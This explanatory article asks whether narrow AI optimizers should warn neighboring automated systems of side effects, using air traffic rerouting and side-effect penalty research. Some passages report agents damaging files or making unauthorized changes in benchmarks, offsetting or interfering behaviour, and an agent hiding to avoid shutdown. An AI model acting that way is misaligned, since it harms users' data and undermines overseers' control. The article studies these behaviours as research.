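# Should a narrow AI optimizer signal its side effects to neighboring automated systems?

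## The problem of burdens an optimizer cannot see

A narrow AI optimizer is an automated system that chooses actions to improve a stated measure for the one subsystem it controls. For example, energy software may work to lower a building's electricity bill, and a routing program may work to cut delay in one stretch of airspace. Few such subsystems are isolated, so an action that improves one part of a network can push work, delay or risk onto another. The optimizer neither controls that other part nor has data on it, so its own figures will show only the improvement. The question is what the optimizer should do when it can predict that its action is likely to burden another part of the network.

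Suppose an optimizer manages air traffic in one region and tries to minimize the delay to its own flights. Thunderstorms close some of the region's routes, and the open ones can't take all the flights that are due. Holding flights on the ground would add a lot of delay, while sending them around the storm through the next region would add little, so the optimizer reroutes them. The controllers in that region now have to fit the extra aircraft in among their own, and they may have no room to spare.

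The next region is the optimizer's neighbor, a separately controlled system whose workload or performance changes with the optimizer's actions. The extra traffic is a side effect, meaning a change that the optimizer causes but its objective does not count. A side effect that makes a neighbor's task harder or more expensive is a burden. Some side effects are harmless or even welcome. For example, the same reroute might relieve a third region further along the original path.

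*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) attributes unwanted side effects to agents' actions affecting aspects of the environment that their models and objectives leave out. One of its examples is a self-driving car that speeds through a puddle and splashes nearby pedestrians, which is optimal if driving is judged by travel time. The car still arrives, and side effects that don't interfere with the agent's own task are typically hard to identify at design time. A reroute is similar, since every flight reaches its destination and the home region's delay figures improve.

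Saisubramanian and colleagues surveyed research on a single agent acting on its surroundings. They listed settings with several agents as an open question because studying them requires knowing how each agent's side effects change the behavior and rewards of the others. Unlike a passive object, a neighboring control system has plans and can prepare or reply, which is why a message is worth considering.

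How much a burden matters depends on coupling, which is how strongly one subsystem's actions change another's results. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Machina Sapiens Urge Rethinking Multi-Agent Paradigms in Critical Infrastructures*, consider independently built AI systems that share roads, power grids and factories, and they write coupling as a rule for how one environment evolves. For two regions A and B the rule reads:

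s_B′ = P_B(s_B, a_A, a_B)

B's next state, s_B′, depends on its present state, s_B, its own action, a_B, and A's action, a_A. If a_A never affected s_B′, the regions would be uncoupled. The same action by A can be harmless when B is quiet and harmful when B is busy, so A cannot work out the size of the burden from its own action alone.

A's objective therefore leaves out the burden on B, and its data leave out B's load. If designers added B's delay to the objective, A would still have to estimate how busy B is. A live feed of B's traffic would not stop A from sending the flights if its objective still left out that delay.

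### How regions share the flow of air traffic

Air traffic flow management matches the number of flights to what controllers and airports can handle. CANSO's *Air Traffic Flow Management (ATFM) Toolkit* (2026), a reference work from the international body of air navigation providers, defines it in terms of aligning demand with available resources. AOPA's *Traffic Flow Management*, a guide from a US pilots' association, says more plainly that there should not be too many airplanes in one place at the same time. The tools are called traffic management initiatives and include reroutes, ground delays and required spacing between aircraft.

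In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) divides this work between regional control centers and a national command center. Each regional center has a traffic management unit that balances flows within its own area, while the command center manages the flow throughout the national airspace (*Section 1. Organizational Missions*). A unit may adjust traffic inside its own facility, for instance by spacing out aircraft passing between sectors, but it must coordinate with adjacent units through the command center, which has the final say on measures that cross facility boundaries (*Section 2. Organizational Responsibilities*). Traffic crosses these boundaries especially in bad weather, and in *National System Strategy Team* (2006) the FAA told facilities to expect calls during storms to accept flights that do not normally come through their area.

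An AI tool now feeds recommendations into this chain. On November 10, 2026, the FAA announced that it was extending SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) from the Washington area to all 22 regional centers. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that the system combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to find congestion before it develops. Specialists in Washington study the output and send scheduling recommendations to the command center in Warrenton, Virginia. The command center forwards them to local facilities, where managers decide whether to act on them and controllers still keep the aircraft apart.

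According to the FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, airlines and the FAA often plan from different data and on different timelines, and they may discover conflicts only when a flight is at the gate, taxiing or already in the air. The FAA presents SMART as a remedy for this lack of shared information. SMART has a national view, so it is closer to a coordinator's tool than to the narrow optimizer in the thunderstorm case.

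The figures published for SMART show how easily a burden can go uncounted. *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026) reports that the FAA credited the tool with helping to reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. These figures cover the rerouted flights but not any extra work for the sectors that took them in, which may have been nothing or considerable. In an October 9 letter released by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), lawmakers complained of little transparency on how the recommendations may affect "already overburdened airspace and air traffic controllers." *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that 24 House Democrats were still asking on November 24 for evidence that the FAA had validated the system before expanding it. The FAA has stressed that SMART does not feed information directly into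 the air traffic control system.

### Missing costs and open conflict

Nobody in the thunderstorm case intends harm, but the system doesn't measure the burden it creates. Saisubramanian and colleagues also set deliberate attacks aside, and they point out that side effects can occur even when an agent pursues a legitimate objective that matches its user's goals.

The energy case that Li and colleagues describe contains both this problem and a direct conflict over charging. An electric car's battery software may learn to restrict charging so that the battery lasts longer, while a smart wall charger learns to deliver as much power as possible when the price is good. Sharing perfect information about their plans would not resolve that conflict. A building's automation software, by contrast, adjusts appliances to the occupants' habits, and its frequent changes of setting produce demand patterns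 unlike those in the load models that utilities use. Making the utility's forecast less accurate does not benefit the building. A short message about the coming load might take almost no effort to send and help the utility prepare for the change in demand.

There is no sharp boundary between a burden missing from an optimizer's objective and an ordinary conflict of interest. Sparing a neighbor usually makes the optimizer perform worse on its own objective, and the greater that loss, the more the omission resembles a conflict.

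### Five responses

An optimizer that predicts a burden can act silently, which in the airspace case means sending the flights and leaving the neighbor to find out. It can hold back, choosing a locally worse action, such as a ground delay, in order to limit the burden. It can give notice, a one-way message that states the planned action and its expected effect, and then go ahead. (A notice to all who may feel the effect is a broadcast.)

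The optimizer can also query its neighbor and wait for a reply before acting. Human traffic managers already do this by telephone. The FAA's *Chapter 18. Traffic Management National, Center, and Terminal* provides for conference calls in which the regional unit, adjacent facilities and the command center discuss a problem together. Lastly, the optimizer can escalate the decision to a person or system with a wider view or more authority. A coordinator, such as the command center, sees several subsystems and can direct or approve their actions.

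These can be mixed. An optimizer might hold back half of its flights and give notice of the rest.

### An invented example with two regions

In a hypothetical example, region A has 10 more flights than it can handle. Each causes 10 minutes of delay if held on the ground and 2 if rerouted through region B. B can handle 20 flights and has either 8 or 18 of its own, with equal probability, but A cannot observe which. Each flight above B's limit adds 30 minutes of delay if B had no warning and 12 if it did, because a warning gives B time to slow or space out its traffic. The aim is to minimize total delay across both regions.

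If A reroutes all ten flights without telling B, the detours add 20 minutes. When B has 8 flights of its own, everything fits. When B has 18, it ends up with 28, eight over the limit, and the lack of warning adds another 8 × 30 = 240 minutes. The table compares this with the alternatives, in minutes, where p is the chance that B is busy and c is the time the exchange adds when A asks.

| Response | B quiet (8 flights) | B busy (18 flights) | Expected at equal odds | Expected for any p |
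|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reroute all ten silently | 20 | 260 | 140 | 20 + 240p |
| Hold all ten | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reroute two, hold eight | 84 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| Reroute all ten with notice | 20 | 116 | 68 | 20 + 96p |
| Ask first | 20 + c | 84 + c | 52 + c | 20 + 64p + c |

Two flights always fit, even on B's busy days, so A can send two without a message and hold the other eight, for a total of 4 + 80 = 84 minutes. This is better than holding all ten, whatever B's load. Giving notice doesn't change the number of excess flights, but it reduces the minutes each one adds. Asking does better because A can send all ten when B is quiet and only two when B is busy.

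A's own measure ranks the plans very differently. It counts 20 minutes against any plan that sends all ten flights and 100 against holding them all. Silent rerouting therefore looks 80 minutes better than holding the flights, although across the two regions it is expected to be 40 minutes worse.

The gap between notifying B and asking B comes from the days when B is busy. On those days, rerouting all ten flights causes 116 minutes of delay even with a warning, which is more than keeping every flight on the ground. A notice doesn't prevent this because it changes only what B does. If A asks first, B's answer can lead A to change its plan.

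The best choice depends on p, the probability that B is busy. Since two flights always fit, the decision concerns the other eight. Sending one of these through B saves 8 minutes in A and creates an expected burden of 30p minutes if A is silent, or 12p if A gives notice. Silent rerouting beats holding the eight only while p is below 8/30, or about 27%. With notice, the limit rises to 8/12, or about 67%. A notice that takes no time is never worse than silence. If a notice takes n minutes to send and read, silence is better when p is below n/144, so a 3-minute notice is worth sending once B is busy more than about 2% of the time.

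Asking is better than giving notice when c is less than 32p, and better than holding back eight flights when c is less than 64(1 − p). At equal odds the first limit is 16 minutes, so A should ask if c is below that and otherwise give notice. When c is 8 minutes, the best choice is giving notice while p is below 25%, asking between 25% and 87.5%, and holding back eight flights above that. An answer is worth little when A could have guessed it. It is worth most at p = 2/3, about 21 minutes, so asking is never the best choice in this example if c is higher than that.

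Escalation has no row in the table because the delay it causes depends on the coordinator. A coordinator that already sees B's traffic can reach the same decisions as the exchange, with a delay of 52 minutes at equal odds plus whatever time the referral adds.

### What the example assumes

The example measures every burden in minutes and counts a minute in B the same as a minute in A. Real burdens are harder to compare. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that it is hard to balance an objective against a side effect when the two are measured in different units, as passenger delay and a controller's workload are.

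The example also assumes that A is honest. If A announces ten flights and sends four, B may have slowed its own traffic for nothing. Asking B requires more than honesty from A, because on a busy day A must hold eight flights and accept 84 minutes when optimizing its own measure would give 20. It also requires honesty from B, which could avoid any burden by always answering that it is full.

The neighbor must also read the notice and be able to adapt. If B does so only a fraction q of the time, each excess flight adds 30 − 18q minutes on average instead of 12. At equal odds, rerouting with notice then adds 140 − 72q minutes on average, which is better than holding back eight flights only if q is above 7/9, meaning B acts on nearly four notices in five. Below that, A does better to reroute two flights and hold back the other eight.

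Finally, the example has only one sender. Suppose a third region also has ten flights too many and asks B on the same quiet afternoon. B has room for 12, so it can truthfully tell each region that ten will fit. Twenty then arrive, putting B eight over its limit. The cautious plan fails in the same way on a busy day, when two flights from each region put B two over. B would observe only the combined result, and Saisubramanian and colleagues note that identifying the agent responsible for such a joint effect needs a separate mechanism.

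## Estimating the burden on others

An optimizer can weigh a burden against its own gains only if it has a number for the burden. Research on side effects gets such numbers by comparing the world after an action with some other state of the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the comparison into a baseline, which is the state that serves as the point of comparison, and a deviation measure, which turns the gap between the actual state and the baseline into a number. At each step the agent receives the reward

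r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

Here r is the reward for the task, s_{t+1} is the state that follows the action, s′_{t+1} is the baseline state, d is the deviation measure, and β sets how heavily deviations count. The agent can still cause side effects when the reward outweighs the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues want an agent to break eggs for an omelette but to walk around a vase when breaking it would save only a few steps.

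### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. This works if the agent is the only source of change, but in the thunderstorm case it isn't. Region B might have 8 flights of its own in the morning and 18 by the afternoon, and a comparison with the morning would attribute the ten extra flights to A.

A starting-state baseline also gives an agent a reason to stop changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior interference and illustrate it with a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer. Nobody can restore the dish once the customer has eaten it, so an agent with this baseline takes the dish off the belt.

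The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. B's own traffic would have grown in that state too, so its growth adds nothing to A's penalty. But this baseline can cause what Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In their example, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase falls and breaks. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent is penalized for as long as the real vase stays whole, and it puts the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward. An optimizer assigned to relieve a congested neighbor could likewise take over some of the neighbor's flights, collect the reward and send them back.

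*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. It compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing at that step, taking everything before it as given. Each action counts once, when the agent takes it, so the agent gains nothing by undoing it later.

Comparing the two states immediately after the action misses delayed effects. If a rerouted flight takes an hour to reach B, then B looks the same a minute after the decision whether or not A sent the flight. The remedy is to run both versions of the world forward, with the agent doing nothing further in either, and compare them later. Turner and colleagues compare them at a single later time, which misses any harm after that. Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences over all future times, with less weight on later ones.

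"Doing nothing" also needs a definition. Krakovna and colleagues define it as an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. This is clear enough for a robot in a grid world, but someone still has to decide what to do with A's ten flights when the optimizer is off. If controllers would reroute them through B by hand, the optimizer's identical reroute would have a measured burden of zero, even with B eight flights over its limit. If the flights would instead have waited on the ground, the same reroute would account for the entire overload. Because a control system that runs all day has no natural baseline, its designers have to choose one.

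### Measuring the deviation

One candidate for the deviation measure is how hard it would be for the agent to return to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues reject it because any irreversible change receives the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred vases gets the same penalty as breaking one. Their alternative, relative reachability, measures how the action affects the agent's ability to reach every possible state.

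They define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max_π E[γ_r^N]

where π is a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state), N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y under that policy, and E stands for the expected value. The discount factor γ_r is at most 1. When it is below 1, a distant state counts as less reachable than a near one, and a state that the agent can never reach counts as zero. Relative reachability is then

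d_RR(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

The formula averages the loss of reachability, compared with the baseline, over every state s in the set S of all states. A state that has become easier to reach contributes zero.

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues proposed, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions R_1, R_2 and so on, besides the agent's real task. Q_{R_i}(s, a) is the most reward of type i that the agent could expect to collect in future if it took action a in state s, with later rewards discounted. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty and the agent's full reward are

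Penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_{R_i}(s, a) − Q_{R_i}(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Σ_i Q_{R_i}(s, ∅)

The division makes the result independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. Turner and colleagues say that λ can loosely express how wrong the designer suspects the stated objective R may be.

The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what the designer wants, and randomly generated ones were enough in small grid worlds. This is because many goals depend on the same things. In a factory, for example, damage to one expensive machine hinders production of every product that needs it.

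Attainable utility preservation penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that expects people to switch it off would keep more of its abilities by hiding, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that.

### Whose options count

Both measures depend on what the agent could do next. The maximum in R(x; y) runs over the agent's own policies, and Q_{R_i} is the reward the agent could collect. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) criticizes earlier work on side effects for considering only the agent's own future abilities.

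A can therefore fail to measure B's overload. Once A has sent its ten flights away, its own airspace is clear and it can do more than if it had kept them. Relative reachability ignores gains, so it could be zero on a day when B is eight flights over capacity. Attainable utility preservation would penalize A's new freedom as a change, but the size of the penalty would be unrelated to B's delay. B's difficulties would count only if they later limited A, for instance because B stopped accepting A's flights.

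An assistant can also give one party more options at another's expense. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies software that maximizes a user's empowerment, meaning the user's control over what happens next, and identifies 106 simulated layouts in which this reduced a bystander's empowerment. Adding the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. This change also lowered the user's reward.

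The mathematics does not force a designer to score only the agent's options. Krakovna and colleagues point out that both measures are cases of one general form,

d(s_t; s′_t) = Σ_x w_x · f(V_x(s′_t) − V_x(s_t))

in which each x is some source of value, V_x(s) is the value of state s according to it, w_x is a weight, and f says whether gains count or only losses. Nothing prevents x from being the neighbor. If V_x is minus B's expected delay and f keeps only the losses, d is the delay that A's action adds in B. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) takes attainable utility preservation in this more general direction. It allows arbitrary scoring functions in place of the Q-values and adjusts λ while the system runs, which gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. B's delay could be one of the scores, provided that someone supplies A with it.

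It is uncertain how well these penalties would carry over to large systems. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) describes impact measures as limited to relatively simple environments such as grid worlds. Averaging over every possible state is feasible in a room with a few dozen squares, but a national airspace has far too many states to list.

### Adding the neighbor's value to the reward

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues include other agents directly in the acting agent's reward. Their method uses value functions, where V(s) is the total reward an agent can expect from state s onward. The acting agent doesn't know the others' value functions, so it uses a finite set of candidates with a probability P(V) for each. The candidates can represent different agents or different guesses about the same agent. For region A, one candidate might describe B on a quiet day and another might describe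 B on a busy day.

In the basic version the acting agent finishes its task first and the others act afterward. Until it finishes, it receives its own reward r_1 multiplied by a weight α_1. On reaching a final state s′ it receives

r_value = α_1 · r_1(s, a, s′) + γ · α_2 · Σ_V P(V) · V(s′)

where γ discounts the future. The added sum is the value that others can expect to get from the world as the agent leaves it. The paper calls the weights α_1 and α_2 caring coefficients. With α_2 at zero the agent is indifferent to everyone else, and with α_1 at zero it ignores its own task.

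Two variants replace the sum with something more cautious. The worst-case version uses only the candidate that gives the final state its lowest value:

min V(s′), over all V with P(V) > 0

The other variant gives no credit for improvement. It compares the final state with the initial state s_0 and caps each value at the initial level:

Σ_V P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s_0))

The expected-value version rewards an agent for helping others as well as for avoiding harm to them. The capped version removes the reward for raising anyone above their initial level, which is closer to the ordinary idea of avoiding side effects. But because its baseline is the starting state, if B's situation gets worse on its own during the day, A can earn credit for restoring it to the morning's level.

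The choice between expected value and worst case can change the plan. With equal weights and the figures from the two-region example, A does best on expected value by giving notice and rerouting all ten flights (68 minutes, against 84 for holding eight back). If A plans for the worst case, in which B is busy and rerouting all ten comes to 116 minutes, it holds eight back. It would do so even if B were busy only one day in a thousand, because worst-case planning treats all probabilities above zero alike. Worst-case planning suits rare disasters better than everyday delay.

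The caring coefficients can differ between agents. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also give a formula with a separate weight for each agent, and another that counts only the worst-off agent's weighted value. The weights have to convert units too, since agents may earn rewards on very different scales.

Neighboring control systems run at the same time, so the version for simultaneous action is the most relevant to them:

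r_sim = α_1 · r_1(s, a, s′) + Σ_i α_i · Σ_j P(r_ij) · r_j^(i)(s, a, s′)

Here i indexes the other agents, r_j^(i) is the j-th guess at agent i's reward function, and P(r_ij) is the probability that this guess is right. At every step, the acting agent gets a share of the reward it believes the others have just received. The candidates are now reward functions, which give an agent's reward at each step, rather than value functions, which give the reward expected from a state onward.

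### What this approach assumes about others

Every version assumes that the other agents follow fixed policies and do not learn. Without this assumption, the acting agent would face an environment whose rules change as its neighbors adapt. The assumption also allows little communication. In the two-region example, a warning is useful only because B adjusts its traffic when it receives one. A fixed policy can include that response, but not B learning to distrust A's notices or bargaining over how many flights to take.

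The basic version needs a task with a clear end, because its reward counts value to others only in a final state. An agent that expects to leave things worse could avoid the bad score by never finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen if every step carries a negative reward, future rewards carry full weight, and at least one policy is certain to finish. A traffic optimizer that runs around the clock has no final state, which is another reason to prefer the simultaneous version.

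The method's most demanding assumption is that the probabilities are given. The paper lists obtaining a realistic distribution as one of its limitations and suggests getting one from observation, simulation or crowdsourcing. It warns that if the distribution is wrong, people may believe a policy protects others when it does not.

*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) offers a less demanding way to estimate a neighbor's values. The agent uses its own standards to estimate how good it would be to be in the other agent's position. It then takes a weighted average of this estimate and the value of its own position, where the weight on its own position is called selfishness. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) combines a similar kind of perspective-taking with a side-effect penalty that uses the stepwise inaction baseline.

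Imagining itself in the other's place makes sense for an air traffic region estimating its burden on another region. If region A knows how much eight excess flights would add to its own delay, it can guess that B would fare about the same. The method would be of little help to a building's automation software trying to estimate what an erratic load costs the electric utility, because the two have almost nothing in common. Even between similar systems, the agent has to know the other's situation. In one of their experiments, Bussmann and colleagues gave the agent the other's location even when the other was out of view.

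### The difference reward

A designer who can score the performance of the whole system doesn't need to model each neighbor's wishes. Let z stand for the states and actions of all agents together and G(z) for the system's performance. Malialis, Devlin and Kudenko (2016), in *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems*, define the difference reward of agent i as

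D_i(z) = G(z) − G(z_−i)

where z_−i is the same system without agent i's contribution. The subtracted term, the counterfactual, does not depend on what agent i does. Any change of action that raises D_i therefore raises G by the same amount, so an agent cannot improve its difference reward at the system's expense. Subtracting the counterfactual also removes much of the effect of other agents' actions. If every agent simply received G, one that did the right thing could still see its reward fall because of somebody else's mistake.

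Tumer and Agogino (2007), in *Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management*, applied the idea to simulated US air traffic. Each agent controls one fix, a point on the ground that flight plans pass over, and sets the miles-in-trail for aircraft heading toward it. In Tumer and Agogino (2008), *Adaptive Management of Air Traffic Flow*, the agents can also order ground delays and reroutes, and the paper notes that such actions can "shift the burden from one region to another." The system score in both papers is

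G(z) = −[(1 − w) · delay(z) + w · congestion(z)]

with w setting the balance between the two. The congestion term covers every sector, so a burden on a neighbor is already part of the score.

In the 2007 paper, a sector over its official capacity adds a congestion penalty that grows exponentially, by about 35% with each further aircraft at the settings used in the simulations. The burden of one more flight therefore depends heavily on how many are already there. The ninth aircraft over the limit adds roughly eight times as much to the penalty as the second.

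### Approximating the counterfactual

Nobody can observe the system without agent i while agent i is in it, so G(z_−i) has to be calculated. This is easiest when each agent uses exactly one unit of a shared resource, as a car does in a traffic lane. In that case, Malialis and colleagues recompute the lane's score with one fewer car.

An agent that sets the spacing for a whole stream of aircraft has no such simple effect. Tumer and Agogino replace its action z_i with a fixed default c_i and ask what the score would have been. An exact answer takes a separate run of the simulator for every agent, or 21 runs per step for 20 agents. To avoid this, they have each agent keep a table of the average aircraft counts it has seen after each of its own actions. With f(z) for the actual counts, the estimated counts under the default action are

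f(z) − E[f(z) | z_i] + E[f(z) | c_i]

The agent takes the actual counts, subtracts the average for the action it took and adds the average for the default. It then puts the result into the congestion and delay formulas, which take microseconds to compute. The estimate is sound if agents choose their actions independently and each aircraft is mainly under one agent's influence. In the simulations, it did nearly as well as the exact calculation with about a twentieth of the computation.

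Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, note that choosing the default action can be a problem. The aristocrat utility avoids this by comparing the result of the agent's action with the average result over all the actions it might have taken, weighted by how likely it was to take each. Calculating it requires either the complete reward function or a simulator that can return to an earlier state and try a different action. Where neither exists, Castellini and colleagues train a neural network to predict the reward from the state and all the agents' actions. Proper and Tumer had earlier used neural networks in a similar way for two air traffic problems.

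### The difference reward for region A

In the two-region example, G is minus the total delay in both regions. If the default action is to hold all ten flights, which causes 100 minutes of total delay, the difference reward of any other plan is 100 minus its total delay. The table shows this reward next to the minutes that A saves on its own measure.

| A's plan | Saving on A's own measure | D if B is quiet | D if B is busy | Expected D at equal odds |
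|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reroute all ten silently | 80 | 80 | −160 | −40 |
| Reroute all ten with notice | 80 | 80 | −16 | 32 |
| Reroute two, hold eight | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Hold all ten | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Silent rerouting on a busy day scores −160 because A saves 80 minutes and B loses 240.

A different default would shift the scores without changing their order. If the default were a world without A's ten flights, every figure for D would be 100 lower. The choice matters more if someone uses D to measure harm, since silent rerouting on a busy day scores −160 under the current default and −260 under the alternative.

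A can calculate the last column from how often B is busy, but it needs B's traffic count to determine which of the two preceding columns applies today.

### Dividing joint harm

When two regions, A and C, each send ten flights through B on the same quiet day without warning, the eight flights over B's limit add 240 minutes of delay. If either region had kept its flights out of B, there would have been no overload. The difference reward therefore assigns the full 240 minutes to each region, 480 in all.

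This is reasonable for guiding one region's choice, because either region could have prevented the entire delay. But it counts the harm twice when used to divide responsibility between them. It can also lead to overcorrection, because B's 12 free places go unused if both regions hold their flights in response.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, divide the harm among robots so that their shares add up to the total. The robots do no damage separately but do some together, for instance when they carry large shelves through a narrow corridor at the same time and block it for human workers. A central monitor calculates the joint penalty R_N(s), then considers the alternatives each robot could have brought about. These alternatives vary only the features that affect the harm, such as the size of the shelf, because moving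 a robot to another location would not show the effect of large shelves.

Each robot first gets a raw score,

b_i(s) = ½ · [R* + ε + R_N(s) − min R_N(s′)]

where the minimum is the lowest joint penalty among robot i's alternatives s′, R* is the largest joint penalty possible, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The robot's blame is its proportion of all the raw scores, multiplied by the joint penalty:

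Blame_i(s) = R_N(s) · b_i(s) / Σ_j b_j(s)

A and C have equal raw scores, so each receives 120 of the 240 minutes. Rustagi and Saisubramanian intend the formula to penalize agents less if they are already doing their best, but it does not reduce their blame to zero. For example, if there is a fourth region whose flights never go near B, and the largest possible penalty is 240 minutes, the raw scores (ignoring ε) are 240 for A, 240 for C and 120 for the fourth region. The fourth region then receives 48 of the 240 minutes despite being uninvolved. Users of the formula therefore have to decide beforehand which agents to include.

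The method also assumes that each robot's state changes only through its own actions and that side effects don't hinder anyone's task. These assumptions fit warehouse bystanders better than control systems in coupled regions, where A's flights alter B's state and make B's job harder. Rustagi and Saisubramanian leave more tightly coupled tasks to future work. Their monitor also needs access to the joint state and the penalty function, so it already has much of the information a coordinator would have.

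### The neighbor's current load

All of these methods need information about the neighbor's present state. A cannot use a value function V(s′) without information about the part of s′ that describes B. Similarly, it needs the aircraft counts to compute G(z) and the joint state to compute R_N(s). Researchers who test today's AI agents for side effects can avoid this difficulty because they build the whole environment and decide in advance what counts as harm.

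*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 150 tasks, each with one hidden test for success and another for a particular kind of damage. In one task, the agent had to write a script that appended a second file to a first without adding the same content again if rerun. One agent did this by emptying the second file, which nobody had asked it to change. Leading agents, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed 95% of the tasks on average, but only 37% without causing the damage tested for. The 37% is not a rate for ordinary work, because every task in the set had already led some weaker agent to cause the damage. What counted as harm varied so much between tasks that each needed its own test, and whoever writes such a test has to know beforehand what might break.

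*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a more general definition, counting as collateral damage any change an agent makes outside a set of authorized ones. Across 11 models and 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, 15.2% of runs included such a change, as did 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was 21% to 22% when the item was part of a series or thread, or had related records in another tool, and 9% to 11% otherwise. This fits the idea that coupling makes side effects more likely, but the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

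A permission check can be automated, but it records only whether the agent overstepped its authority, not how much harm followed. If A has authority to reroute flights, sending 10 through B is authorized whether B has 8 flights of its own or 18.

The neighbor may lack information too. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives the example of a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and slows it down for other users. The company can see the traffic but cannot identify the account behind it, so it doesn't know whom to contact. The agent's operator could stop the queries but may not know that the service has slowed down.

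Feedback after each reroute would help A only in part. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that when an outside authority tells an agent about its side effects, the agent may only need to observe the conditions that trigger them. Here the trigger is B's load, which A does not observe. If B reported its extra delay after every silent reroute of ten flights, A would eventually learn that the average is 120 minutes, but it still could not tell whether today's reroute would cause B no extra delay or 240 minutes of it. Weather and time of day might help A guess B's load, but the actual figure is in B's system.

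## Holding back

An optimizer with an estimate of its neighbor's burden can act on that estimate without sending any message. For instance, region A can keep some of its ten flights on the ground if it estimates that region B is probably busy. US traffic managers similarly try measures inside their own facility first. How many flights A should hold depends on how its designers build the estimate into its decisions.

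### Putting a price on the burden

The most direct method is to subtract the burden, multiplied by a weight, from the optimizer's own objective. Suppose A counts each minute of B's delay as β minutes of its own. Holding one of the eight flights that might not fit adds 8 minutes of delay in A, while sending it silently adds an expected 15 minutes in B at equal odds. A therefore holds the flight when 15β is more than 8, or when β is above about 0.53. The same comparison applies to all eight flights, so A sends them all at a weight of 0.5 and holds them all on the ground at 0.6.

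Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues found similar jumps when they varied their caring coefficients in a grid world modeled on Minecraft. Two agents each need wood, a hammer and the only key to a factory, where they make a box before leaving. One agent learns how to act and the other follows a fixed routine. If the learner leaves with the key, the other agent can't finish and loses 100 points. The table shows each agent's final points when the learner's weight on its own reward was 1.

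| Weight on the other agent | What the learner does | Learner | Other agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The learner loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the other agent 90, so returning it is worthwhile at any weight above 1/90. By waiting, the learner loses 8 points and saves the other agent 8, so waiting is worthwhile only at a weight above 1. A very small weight therefore prevented most of the harm, and larger weights only moved points from one agent to the other.

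Larger weights can also lower the combined reward. In a version where the agents took turns, the first could leave extra materials at the factory for the second. At high weights it did so, even though the second agent could have fetched them with the same effort or less. The combined reward was highest at an intermediate weight.

Extra care for one agent may harm a third. In another of their examples, agent 2 has a garden on the shortest path to an exit and loses 20 points when anyone walks through it. An acting agent that gives agent 2 no weight takes the shortest path, and at a weight of 1 it walks around the garden. At a weight of 10, it counts each walk through the garden as 200 points of harm, so it spends 50 points on a fence, which forces agent 3 to take the longer path too.

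### Limiting the loss

A weight requires an exchange rate between the optimizer's own measure and the burden, which designers may not have. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, rank the two objectives instead. The agent's own task comes first, but the agent may give up a fixed amount of expected reward, called the slack, in order to reduce side effects. If V* is the best expected reward for the task and δ is the slack, the agent looks for the policy with the smallest side-effect penalty among those that satisfy

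V(π) ≥ V* − δ

If A's designers allow it 30 minutes of slack, A can hold three flights, since each adds 8 minutes to A's own delay, and then send seven. On a busy day, this puts B five flights over its limit instead of eight and cuts B's extra delay from 240 minutes to 150.

In a longer task, the agent spreads the slack, δ, over time. At each step it may choose any action whose expected reward is within (1 − γ)δ of the best, where γ is the discount factor. In the experiments γ is 0.95, so the allowance at each step is a twentieth of the slack.

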